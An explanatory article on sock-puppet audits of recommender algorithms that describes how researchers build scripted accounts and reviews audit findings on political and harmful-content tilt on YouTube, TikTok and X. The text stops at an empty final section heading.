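# Sock-puppet audits of recommender algorithms

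## How a sock-puppet audit works

A recommender system is software that chooses which of the many items on a website or app to show a particular person, such as the next video on YouTube, the next clip on TikTok or the next post on X. It bases the choice on data about that person, above all what they have watched, liked or skipped. A sock-puppet audit tests such a system from outside. Researchers write a script that runs a fake account (the sock puppet, or puppet for short), have it watch or browse material they have chosen, and record what the platform then recommends.

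Auditors usually have to work from outside because companies guard the code, training data and user logs as trade secrets. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) explains that auditors therefore get "black-box" access at most, meaning they can feed the system inputs and look at the outputs. X has released the source code of its recommendation pipeline, but not the model weights (the numbers the system learned from data) or the live data, so nobody outside the company can check what the code does to a real feed.

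### Origins

The idea is older than the web. To find out whether a landlord discriminates, an investigator sends two testers who match in income, job and manner but differ in race, and checks whether the landlord tells both that the flat is available. In the job-market version, researchers send employers near-identical résumés under different names. Both methods deceive the people being tested. Researchers accept this because, according to Urman et al. (2024), often no other method will uncover the discrimination and document it reliably.

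Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, applied the method to internet platforms and named the sock-puppet audit. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, later returned the method to housing, where it began, by training puppets with particular demographic profiles to test housing sites.

Two similar methods are easy to confuse with a sock-puppet audit. In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what the platform showed them, so the behaviour is real but the researchers don't control it. In an audit through a platform's research interface, researchers request data from the company's servers and see what the company has decided to release. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, described versions of all three methods for regulators who want to inspect platforms.

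### Building the puppet

The researcher first creates an account or opens a logged-out browser session, which the platform can recognise only by its cookies. An account keeps a watch history, and the researcher can use controls such as deleting a video from it. However, creating an account requires an email address and often a birth date, and platforms prohibit fake accounts. A logged-out session is easier to set up and starts with no history, but researchers can learn little from it about people who stay signed in for years.

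Researchers have to take steps to make each puppet start without a history. For a TikTok audit, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, reset the advertising identifier on each simulated phone, skipped the screen of questions about new users' interests, and refused the app access to the contact list. Otherwise, one puppet's earlier activity could affect the next one's feed.

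The puppet then acquires a history in the training phase. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had each logged-in puppet watch 40 videos on one topic, each for up to 30 minutes. They cite earlier work suggesting that YouTube's recommendations change little until an account has watched for about ten minutes, so an audit can find "no personalisation" simply because its puppets watched too little. On TikTok, even short views count as signals. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, a "skip" was a view of random length between 0.2 and 2 seconds, roughly the time a person would take to swipe past a video.

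A puppet's history can also come from the websites it visits outside the platform. Google's trackers are on a large share of news sites, and its privacy policy allows it to use the data they collect to personalise its other products. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, therefore trained logged-out puppets on news articles. Each puppet first watched one sports video, because YouTube's homepage stays empty until a visitor has watched something. It then read 20 articles, spending up to a minute on each, and returned to the homepage. The design repeats this daily for five days. Some puppets used Chrome with its default settings, which let the trackers through, and others used Brave, which blocks them.

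The first results cover 100 puppets. In Chrome, the recommended videos became slightly more similar in wording to claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Cosine similarity, a measure of closeness between texts with a maximum of 1, rose by 0.0134. It did not rise in Brave. The effect is small and comes from a preliminary run, and a video debunking a false claim would also score as similar to it. Still, the difference between browsers is a reason to doubt that watch history is the only input worth controlling.

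In the observation phase, the puppet's script records recommendations, and the result can depend on where on the platform it records them. Liu and colleagues found that training clearly raised the topic's share of the homepage, though never above half, while up-next recommendations (the ones beside the current video) hardly changed. Recording can also change the feed. Kaplan and colleagues needed every clip's web address, but pressing "Share" to get it might have counted as a sign of interest, so they collected the addresses from the app's intercepted network traffic instead.

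Researchers then have to label the recommended videos. For *Empire Amplifier*, an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) had research assistants label the languages in 10,741 videos. Liu and colleagues used lists of channels that other researchers had already sorted by topic. Kaplan and colleagues had a language model label each video from its description, hashtags and account details, and checked its labels against those of four human raters. The model's cooking labels matched the human majority about 94% of the time, but it missed roughly a fifth of the cooking videos, so the reported cooking shares are probably too low.

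The last step is to compare the trained puppets' recommendations with those given to a group of untrained puppets. Escher and colleagues trained puppets on Kyrgyz-language cartoons to imitate a child who likes them, and YouTube then tended to offer them fewer Kyrgyz-language videos than it offered brand-new users. Without the new users for comparison, the study could not have shown that the number was low.

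### Identical accounts, different feeds

Two puppets with the same history will still get different recommendations, because the system is partly random, new videos appear every minute, and companies run experiments on subsets of their users. An auditor who compares one trained puppet with one untrained puppet can't tell how much of the difference comes from these factors rather than the training.

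To account for random variation, auditors usually run twins, accounts that follow the same script at the same time, and treat the difference between them as the noise level. Suppose 40% of recommendations to trained accounts are about cooking, compared with 10% for untrained accounts, and twins differ by an average of 5 percentage points. The training gap is 30 points, six times the average difference between twins, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

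Now suppose the trained accounts had got 14%. A gap of 4 points is smaller than the typical gap between twins, and a single pair of accounts would settle nothing. More accounts would help. If the scatter follows a bell curve, an average twin gap of 5 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points for one account. With 20 accounts in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages drops to about 1.4 points, and the 4-point gap starts to look real. (Whether 40% is *too much* cooking is a separate matter. Someone who has just sat through 40 cooking videos may be delighted.)

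Twin accounts diverge over time, though, because each one reacts to a slightly different feed. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this by cloning accounts. They recorded the traffic in which TikTok's app reports what an account has watched, rewrote it to appear to come from a new account, and sent it to TikTok's servers. This gave the new account the old one's viewing history without playing any videos. To check that this worked, they cloned an account trained on cooking videos four times and pulled the next 200 videos queued for the original, the four clones and three accounts with no history. The clones' share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and well above that of the accounts with no history.

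Cloning an account lets researchers compare how different behaviour would have changed its recommendations. In a first test on cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking videos. Accounts that skipped them got 16%, and accounts that pressed "Not Interested" got 4.75%, which was no longer distinguishable from an unpersonalised feed.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in most runs, but they worked equally well in two of the five cooking runs. When accounts that had been skipping went back to watching, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and only two of the five betting runs, so a single betting run could have given either result.

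### Deciding what the puppet watches next

After training, researchers need a method for choosing the puppet's next click. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as "always open the first up-next video" or "watch anything about fitness and skip the rest". Such rules are easy to implement and repeat, but they don't reflect how people watch YouTube. Another method is to replay a real person's viewing history, video by video, which is how counterfactual bots begin. This uses real choices, but they don't adapt to what the puppet is shown, because the person made them from recommendations the puppet may never receive.

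In the newest approach, a language model plays a character and decides how to respond to each post. Morosini and colleagues used this method on X with 1,120 accounts between 5 and 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, drawing age, sex, race, education and city from census data and political type from a Pew Research Center classification. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account was scheduled for eight daily sessions of about ten minutes each, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

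Their design also addresses an older confusion. In an ordinary audit, a puppet posing as a 55-year-old conservative has both a different birth date and different clicks from one posing as a 25-year-old progressive, and a gap between their feeds could come from either. Morosini and colleagues hold the behaviour fixed and change only what the platform can see. For a persona $p$, the effect of stating an age of 55 instead of 25 is then

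$$\text{effect}_p = \bar{Y}_p(55) - \bar{Y}_p(25)$$

where $\bar{Y}_p(a)$ is the average outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, over accounts that behave like that persona and state an age of $a$. The same subtraction works for location and gender. Each persona had 80 accounts in four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's own details, and the other three changed the apparent location, age or gender.

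The contrast between the feeds came out clearly. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed, and their share was 23.3% higher in For You, which works out at about 18.4%. Toxic posts rose by 39.2%, but from a base of 3.9%, so to something like 5.4%. Left-leaning posts showed no significant change overall. Splitting the accounts by politics gives a stranger picture:

| Change in share, For You against Following | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
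|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic posts | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

The left-leaning personas didn't see more left-leaning posts, which suggests that X wasn't simply showing accounts posts that matched their politics.

Changing the visible age, gender or location had no reliable effect on average. Two of 18 estimates were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. When each persona was analyzed separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, while about 13 would be expected by chance. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the changes affected no persona. Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory, which seems right given only 20 accounts per group.

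The age, gender and location comparisons depend little on how well GPT-4o imitates a real user, because the same model ran the accounts on both sides and a constant bias cancels out. The comparison between feeds depends on it more. GPT-4o chose whom each account followed from X's own page of suggestions, so it helped fill the Following feed that serves as the baseline, and its likes shaped the For You feed. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the percentages combine the effect of a wider pool of posts with the effect of ranking. Also, every account was new, and the audit took place in a month when American politics was unusually prominent.

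### What can happen and how often it does

A puppet can show that a platform will serve certain material to an account that behaves in a certain way. How often real people see that material depends on how many of them behave that way, which the audit does not measure.

In a December 2026 test of TikTok called *The Looks Trap*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, set up accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. The Center's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, describes the test. Within eight minutes, one account received harmful "looksmaxxing" content, which promotes extreme diets, drugs or bodily injury as ways to improve the face and physique. Another received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes. By the second hour, the Center counted one in four recommended posts as breaking TikTok's own rules.

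Faisal (2026), in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...*, describes six accounts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland that scrolled for two hours and collected 6,781 posts. The researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building to simulate anxiety about the body. TikTok showed five of the six accounts at least one suicide or self-harm post. The company replied that the experiment did not reflect how teenagers typically use the app, and that six simulated accounts can't represent all teenagers.

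TikTok's reply is correct about frequency, but it doesn't refute the other claim. If a platform's rules are supposed to keep self-harm videos away from 13-year-olds, one account that receives them within five minutes is enough to show that they can fail. The Center's most striking figure, a 19-fold rise in suicide and self-harm recommendations, compares the same accounts before and after the researchers simulated worsening anxiety. It therefore measures how strongly the feed responded to that behaviour and doesn't estimate what a boy who just opens the app and scrolls would see.

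Adding puppets only measures more precisely how the system treats scripted accounts, and this is true even of the YouTube audit that ran 100,000 of them. Estimating how many real boys the Center's result applies to would require knowing how many 13-year-olds linger on and like such videos at anything near that rate. That information is in TikTok's logs and on the boys' own phones.

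## Evidence that recommendations tilt what accounts are shown

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The worry was that YouTube recommends videos that keep people watching, and that watching them leads to recommendations for more of the same or for something stronger. YouTube's chief product officer had said that about 70% of viewing came from recommendations, so even a slight push in one direction could reach a lot of people.

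The early audits of this question used puppets with no viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, a preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), describes two of them. Ribeiro and colleagues found that about 5% of the recommendation paths they followed led from moderate channels to extreme ones, while Ledwich and Zaitsev found 16%. Both figures apply to visitors YouTube knows nothing about, but the concern was about people with a viewing history. Puppets without one can't set off the feedback loop between what people watch and what YouTube recommends.

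### A hundred thousand trained puppets

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues published the final version of their audit in 2023 as *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They ran 100,000 puppets in five political groups, from very left to very right. To train each puppet, they had it watch 100 random videos from its own group for 30 seconds each. The puppets were logged out because Google accounts require phone verification, which is hard to do for 100,000 accounts. For each puppet, a script then recorded the homepage, opened a seed video drawn at random from all five groups' training videos, and followed the up-next recommendations for 20 steps.

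To place videos politically, Haroon and colleagues looked at who shared them on Twitter. For the people who had tweeted a video, they counted how many well-known partisan accounts of the right ($R$) and of the left ($L$) those people followed:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

If the count is 18 on the right and 2 on the left, the slant is (18 − 2)/(18 + 2), or +0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1. Videos at +0.6 or above count as very right, those between +0.2 and +0.6 as right, and those between −0.2 and +0.2 as center, with matching cut-offs on the left.

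The score describes a video's audience, not its content, so a calm interview scores as very right if only conservatives share it, and a furious one scores as center if both sides do.

Training pulled the homepage toward the puppet's own side, and more strongly on the right:

| Homepage recommendations | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First video from the puppet's own group | 58.0% | 65.5% |
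| First video from the puppet's side (both groups) | 77% | 81.7% |
| First eight videos, from the puppet's side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First video from the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |

YouTube did more than recommend videos from channels the puppets had already watched. In a side test, Haroon and colleagues trained just over thirty puppets on MSNBC alone and just over thirty on Fox News alone. Almost every first recommendation matched the politics of the channel a puppet had watched, but only 23 of the MSNBC puppets' 184 homepage videos came from MSNBC, and 21 of the Fox puppets' 176 came from Fox.

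### Along the trail

A system that gives people more of what they watched can be expected to show them homepages that suit their tastes. The worry about radicalization also requires that following the recommendations leads viewers to kinds of content they hadn't already been watching.

For very-right puppets, very-right videos were 37% more common at the end of the trail than among the seed videos. For very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed about level. The very-right share rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one step, then ended lower. If a fifth of the seeds came from each group, as in the preprint, very-right videos went from 20% to 34% at the first click and were at about 27% by the twentieth. Haroon and colleagues interpret the later part of the curve as rising, but the biggest jump came when YouTube first steered a puppet from a random video back toward its own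 history.

Haroon and colleagues also checked whether the videos became more extreme. Among the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched, the average slant moved from +0.77 to +0.79. Among the very-left videos that very-left puppets watched, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These shifts are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with this many puppets, but the researchers consider them too small to matter. The test includes only videos that already score beyond 0.6, so it can't detect a puppet moving from mild videos to very-right ones.

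In their preprint, Haroon and colleagues wrote that YouTube directs users, especially right-leaning ones, to "increasingly radical content", and reported a move from +0.78 to +0.83 on the right. In the published version, that shift was 0.02 instead of 0.05, and they concluded that there was no meaningful rise in extremity. Both versions list the same 9,930,110 training views and 5,393,820 test views, so the difference comes from the analysis, not from a change in YouTube.

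Recommendations to "problematic" channels became more common along the trail, rising from 1.2% at step 1 to 2.5% at step 10. Haroon and colleagues took the label from lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had compiled. The lists are broad, covering QAnon and white-identity channels but also socialists and religious conservatives. The measured rate falls after step 10, but the later figures are probably too low because the lists cover fewer of the channels that appear late in the trail.

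A rate of 2.5% looks negligible, yet 36.1% of puppets met at least one such recommendation, and 40% of the very-right ones did. None of these channels had been part of the training. Small rates add up over a long trail. With a 2% chance at each of 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one encounter is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The steps in a real trail aren't independent draws, since the share of puppets with an encounter levelled off around step 10. But the calculation shows how both figures can be true, because one measures how much of the feed such channels fill and the other how many viewers would come across one if they let the recommendations play.

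The main limit of the audit, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, is that their puppets took every recommendation. The audit has no data on what real people click on, or on what they would have chosen for themselves.

### Does YouTube lean right or left?

Haroon and colleagues also conclude that YouTube's recommendations have a right-wing bias. Besides the differences in the table, they point to the center puppets, whose first homepage video was right or very right 44.4% of the time and center only 30.1% of the time. They also trained just over thirty puppets on a balanced mix of 40% very-left, 20% center and 40% very-right videos, and those puppets' homepages leaned heavily right. This is the clearest evidence of a tilt because the input was balanced, but it comes from a small number of puppets.

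A few months earlier, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) at New York University Abu Dhabi had published the opposite result in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. They ran 360 logged-in accounts on phones. Each account watched 30 videos from one of six political classes, then 30 from a second, usually different class. The researchers counted how many videos from the second class an account watched before that class outnumbered the first in its recommendations. Switching from Far Right to Far Left took 2 videos on average, while switching from Far Left to Far Right took 29. Switching from Right to Left took one video, but accounts trained on Left videos never switched to Right within the 30.

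Recommendations to brand-new accounts also tilted left. Only 3% were news or politics, but of those, 42% were Left and 6% Right, with most of the rest in the center.

These findings probably conflict partly because the studies labelled videos differently. Ibrahim and colleagues gave each video its channel's label, using lists from earlier research that count late-night talk shows as Left. Talk shows have a wide audience, so an account may "enter" the Left class because YouTube has recommended some popular comedy to it. This matters less for the new accounts, where the team counted only videos that YouTube files under news and politics. Haroon and colleagues scored videos one by one. They note in the preprint that a channel label would put all of CNN's videos on the left, including pro-Trump clips that their own method scored as right.

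The two teams also measured different things. Haroon and colleagues measured how one-sided a feed became after one-sided viewing, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured how fast a feed changed when the viewing changed. A system could give right-wing viewers a more one-sided feed and drop right-wing videos sooner once those viewers watched something else. Both papers would then be correct about that system, even though their headlines contradict each other.

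Popularity is another possible explanation. Left videos had the most views of any class in the dataset, and Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for the number of videos in each class but not for views. But popularity can't explain the gap between the extremes, since Far Right videos had more views than Far Left ones.

The direction of the political tilt differs even between two reports on the same dataset. In the preprint, Haroon and colleagues found that center puppets saw more left-leaning than right-leaning videos along the trail of recommendations. In the published version, they write that moderate puppets see more right-leaning content than anything else. Neither team's headline finding about YouTube's politics deserves much weight. Both teams' results do show that recommendations follow an account's history and that there is no strong general pull toward the extremes. When Ibrahim and colleagues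 let their accounts follow the top recommendation 30 times, the strongest pull was toward the center.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok viewers have less choice, because the app picks the next video and they can only watch it or swipe. Much of the Abu Dhabi team audited TikTok during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published the results in *Nature* as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026).

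Each week from 30 April 2024, researchers set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones, with faked locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. The partisan accounts were trained by watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels for a minute each, then left idle for a day. They then scrolled the For You feed for six days, watching each video for up to ten seconds. Three Georgia accounts each week skipped the training. Of 567 runs, 323 were usable, and these collected 284,093 recommended videos.

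Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro) to label the video transcripts, and decided by vote among the models whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. They counted pro-Republican and anti-Democratic videos as Republican-aligned, and pro-Democratic and anti-Republican videos as Democratic-aligned.

The team reports in its abstract that Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did (11.8% in the results section), and that Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. These figures make sense only as percentage points of the *political* videos, because that is how they add up to the reported overall skew of about 0.2. So out of every 100 political videos, a Republican-trained account got 11 or 12 more from its own side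 than a Democratic-trained account got from its own.

The gap is smaller as a share of the whole feed. In the preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), political videos make up between 22% and 32% of the transcribed videos shown to partisan accounts, so the 11.5-point gap comes to about three videos in every hundred.

Attacks account for most of the cross-party gap. Of the political videos shown to Democratic accounts, 14.2% attacked Democrats, while 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts attacked Republicans. Videos praising the other side were rare, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts. These shares imply a cross-party gap of 9 points rather than 7.5, perhaps because one calculation pools all the videos and the other averages over accounts. In a blog post about the study, *Auditing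 TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team writes that Democratic accounts "were flooded" with anti-Democratic material. The phrase is strong, given that this material made up about one in seven of the political videos those accounts were shown.

Those attacks are also not necessarily all Republican-aligned. A left-wing video condemning Joe Biden over Gaza is anti-Democratic but not Republican, and it could easily appeal to a young Democrat. The preprint lists 239 anti-Democratic videos about Israel and Gaza and only 17 pro-Republican ones. Its labels don't distinguish left-wing criticism from right-wing criticism, so some of the "cross-party" material may have come from the viewer's own side.

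### Could popularity explain it?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a neutral system that promotes popular videos could produce the same tilt simply because Republican videos were more popular. They built 48 simple models of such a system (the methods section counts 39). For each week, a model drew a random sample from the videos the puppets had seen up to then, giving more weight to videos with more likes, shares, comments or followers. Every model produced a smaller Republican skew than the real feeds, and many produced a Democratic skew.

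The researchers also combined comments, likes, shares and plays into a single score, in the way that most favored Republican videos. Even then, the Republican lead on that score would have to be 9.4 times as large to explain the whole tilt.

This makes visible popularity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't account for private data such as how long people watch each video, which could matter more than likes. The models also included only videos that TikTok had already shown to the puppets, so they test how the feed divided up that pool, not how the pool formed.

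The training was also uneven. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones mostly belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers by the kind of creator they watch, the two sets of accounts differed in more than party, because one looked like an audience for members of Congress and the other like an audience for influencers. The number of training videos doesn't explain the result, since the Republican accounts watched fewer and still got the more congenial feeds.

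Only 22.8% of the unique videos had English transcripts. The team checked a sample of the others by hand and found less political content but a similar partisan balance. Every account was new and posed as someone aged 22 to 24, so the audit covers a young adult's first week on the app. Data collection ended on 11 November, when TikTok increased its bot detection.

TikTok's objection to the looksmaxxing test, that the accounts behaved unnaturally, is weaker here because both sets of accounts followed the same script. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim to know the cause of the skew, which could be a rule in the software, the supply of videos, or how other users respond to them. They write in the blog post that the findings don't show TikTok "deliberately put its thumb on the scale". The team found a left tilt on one platform and a right tilt on the other, which counts somewhat in its favor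 because a politically motivated team wouldn't be expected to produce that result.

### How much politics there is to tilt

The balance of political videos matters less if there are few of them. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 puppets around the same election. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 other political videos per browsing session. Most of the election material came from ordinary users, not news organizations. The accounts in the *Nature* audit probably saw more politics because they began by watching up to 400 partisan videos in a row, which few real users would do.

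TikTok doesn't hold back every interest in this way. For *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and elsewhere gave puppets different interests and found that the feed usually adapted strongly within the first 200 videos. The more a feed concentrated on the puppet's interest, the less varied its hashtags became. In the 2025 preprint, four puppets interested in gaming got feeds that were 53% to 66% gaming videos. The news puppets of Ge and colleagues, by contrast, would have had to scroll through several sessions to find one news video.

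## Evidence that viewers' own choices matter more

If an account watches far-right videos and YouTube then recommends more of them, YouTube is clearly responding to what the account watched, but this doesn't show what a person with the same history would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) make this objection to earlier audits, including the one by Haroon and colleagues, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Suppose two people have identical tastes, and one ignores every recommendation while the other clicks only on recommendations. If they end up watching equally partisan videos, the recommendations didn't affect how partisan the second person's viewing was, even if the recommendations themselves look partisan.

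### Four bots with one history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues began with real viewing histories. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, had tracked the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From panel members who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, the researchers took stretches of 120 consecutive videos. They used each stretch as follows:

1. Four logged-in bots watch the first 60 videos in the person's order, so YouTube has the same record for all four.
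2. One of them, the control bot, continues with the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stop copying and follow a rule for 60 videos. One always opens the first up-next video, one picks at random from the top 30 up-next videos, and one picks at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

About 66% of the histories were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were mostly far-right. A random sample would have contained very few heavy partisans, so the researchers chose 32 centrist histories and 93 far-right ones of varying intensity. They ran each of the 125 histories up to three times and collected 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos. The far-right histories came from a pool of 90 people, a small base for conclusions about heavy partisans.

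Each video got the partisan score of its channel. Scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. (A score of 0.10 is therefore well to the right here, though it would count as center on Haroon's scale.) The estimated preference is the control bot's score minus the rule-following bot's:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

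A positive number means that the person's own next choices were further right than the videos the rule selected. Hosseinmardi and colleagues then modelled how this gap depends on the training history:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}} = \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 n_C + \beta_3 n_R + \beta_4 n_{fR}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps since training, and the three $n$ terms are the numbers of center, right and far-right videos among the 60 training videos.

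| | First up-next video | Random up-next video | Random homepage video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept ($\alpha$) | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Each center video | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| Each far-right video | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.002 |

For someone whose 60 training videos were half center and half far right, the predicted gap for the bot that always opens the first up-next video is 0.029 − 0.030 + 0.090 = 0.089, a little over one standard deviation. The published coefficients have only three decimals, so after multiplication by 30 the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.12. Anywhere in that range, the person's own choices were clearly more partisan than the recommendations.

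The moderating effect reported by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is a finding about heavy far-right viewers and shouldn't be extended to the typical viewer. They take the positive intercepts as confirmation that recommendations moderate what people watch, but the intercept is the prediction for a history with no center, right or far-right videos, which describes hardly anyone in the sample. For 60 center videos, the same formula gives 0.029 − 0.060 = −0.031, so the recommendations would be slightly to the right of the person's choices. Rounding could account for that whole difference, and the researchers' own comparison shows only small gaps for centrists.

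The step coefficient $\beta_1$ was zero to three decimals, so the gap did not change over the 60 videos. This fits the very small drift that Haroon and colleagues found along their trails.

The results were similar when the researchers used far-left histories, when they subscribed the 17 heaviest far-right accounts to their three most-visited channels, and when they filled in estimates for the 20% of videos that had no score. They also tested whether YouTube overreacts when someone watches several far-right videos in a row. Earlier work had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing afterwards. In the bot experiment, the person's later choices generally moved further from the recommendations after a burst, which suggests that a burst reflects a change in what the person wants.

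### How quickly YouTube forgets

Critics also accuse YouTube of continuing to recommend extreme videos to people who have lost interest in them. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used 44 far-right viewing histories. One bot watched 120 videos from such a history. Another watched the first 30 of those videos, then 90 from a randomly chosen centrist's history.

After the second bot had watched about 30 centrist videos, its up-next recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. Its homepage was also roughly neutral on average by then, but still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching to centrist ones, their up-next recommendations changed just as fast, but their homepages took longer.

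Watching 30 videos takes a little under two hours by the experiment's estimate of watch time, which isn't long. But the bot had a ready-made list of moderate videos. A person would have to find them while YouTube was still recommending far-right ones.

No bot went back to far-right viewing either, so YouTube may have kept a record of the interest and just stopped using it for recommendations. In Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit, a skipped topic often returned once the accounts started watching it again.

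### Compared with what?

Haroon's and Hosseinmardi's results can both be right, although they look contradictory. Suppose a person's own choices average 0.10 on the partisan scale, a bot with the same history that follows recommendations averages 0.06, and a centrist's account averages 0.00. An auditor who compares accounts with different histories, here the bot's and the centrist's, will report that the bot's recommendations are 0.06 more partisan, while one who compares the bot with the person will report that they are 0.04 less partisan than the person's own choices.

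Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, argue that people use "amplification" to mean several things. It can mean that an algorithm shows more of something than a baseline algorithm would, that it distributes the thing at all, or that users lack control over what they see. The right comparison depends on the decision. A regulator considering whether to require chronological feeds needs to compare the current feed with a chronological one, as Morosini and colleagues did on X, rather than with a centrist's account or a partisan's viewing history.

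Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, propose a baseline built on people's tastes. (Horta Ribeiro and West also worked on the counterfactual bots.) If $m_{ij}$ is how much user $i$ values video $j$, the baseline for a topic $q$ is

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}$$

where $C$ is the whole catalog. This is the share of their viewing that the user would give to the topic if they picked from everything on the site according to taste. The system amplifies a topic for that user only if they end up watching more of it than this.

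One simulation had 600 users, 600 videos and a simple recommender that suggested whatever similar users had watched. Extreme videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. When users started with one far-right video and clicked at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose by taste, they never watched more extreme material than the baseline. So the same recommender can produce both the tilt toward extreme videos found in sock-puppet audits and the weak effect suggested by viewing logs.

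Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof because they ran it with one set of parameters. The result depends on how niche a topic is, not its politics, so Japanese carpentry could behave the same way. The model also fixes everyone's tastes at the start, so it can't show a recommender gradually giving people a taste for extreme videos, which is what Tufekci feared.

### The control has already met the algorithm

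A similar problem affects the counterfactual bots. The control bot copies a person who used YouTube with recommendations on, so some of that person's 120 videos may well have been recommended. Morosini and colleagues point out that a user's history is a product of earlier recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats rabbit holes as something algorithms and users produce together, rather than blaming one or the other. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge the feedback loop in their introduction, yet in their formula they attribute the whole gap to the person's preference.

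That could be misleading. For example, the person who averages 0.10 might have found half of those videos through searches and links, with an average of 0.04, and the other half through recommendations, with an average of 0.16 because they always clicked on the most partisan suggestion. A bot picking at random from the same suggestions might still average 0.06. Under the formula, the recommender would then appear to have a moderating effect, even though this person might have watched milder videos if YouTube had recommended nothing.

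The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than it was designed to test, which is that heavy partisans who let YouTube choose would, on average, see videos that are less partisan than the ones they now choose for themselves. What they would watch on a YouTube without recommendations is still unknown.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which they doubt changed YouTube's response, though they can't rule it out. The bots ran in early 2023 on histories from 2021 and 2022, so the control bot was replaying old choices while the others received current recommendations. The histories don't include viewing on phones, and the partisan scores are for channels, not individual videos. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce "borderline" content, so the results don't show whether earlier critics were right about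 the system they described.

Newer designs address some of these limitations. Kaplan and colleagues' cloned TikTok accounts allow a similar comparison without replaying every video, but they aren't meant to imitate real people. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes software agents trained on interviews with short-video users and records of their browsing. Unlike the control bot, these agents can react to what the platform shows them. In experiments that changed the agents' behavior, some platforms adjusted their feeds more readily than others, so YouTube's forgetting time may not apply elsewhere. However, the agents still learned their habits from browsing that a recommender had helped shape.

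### What people click on

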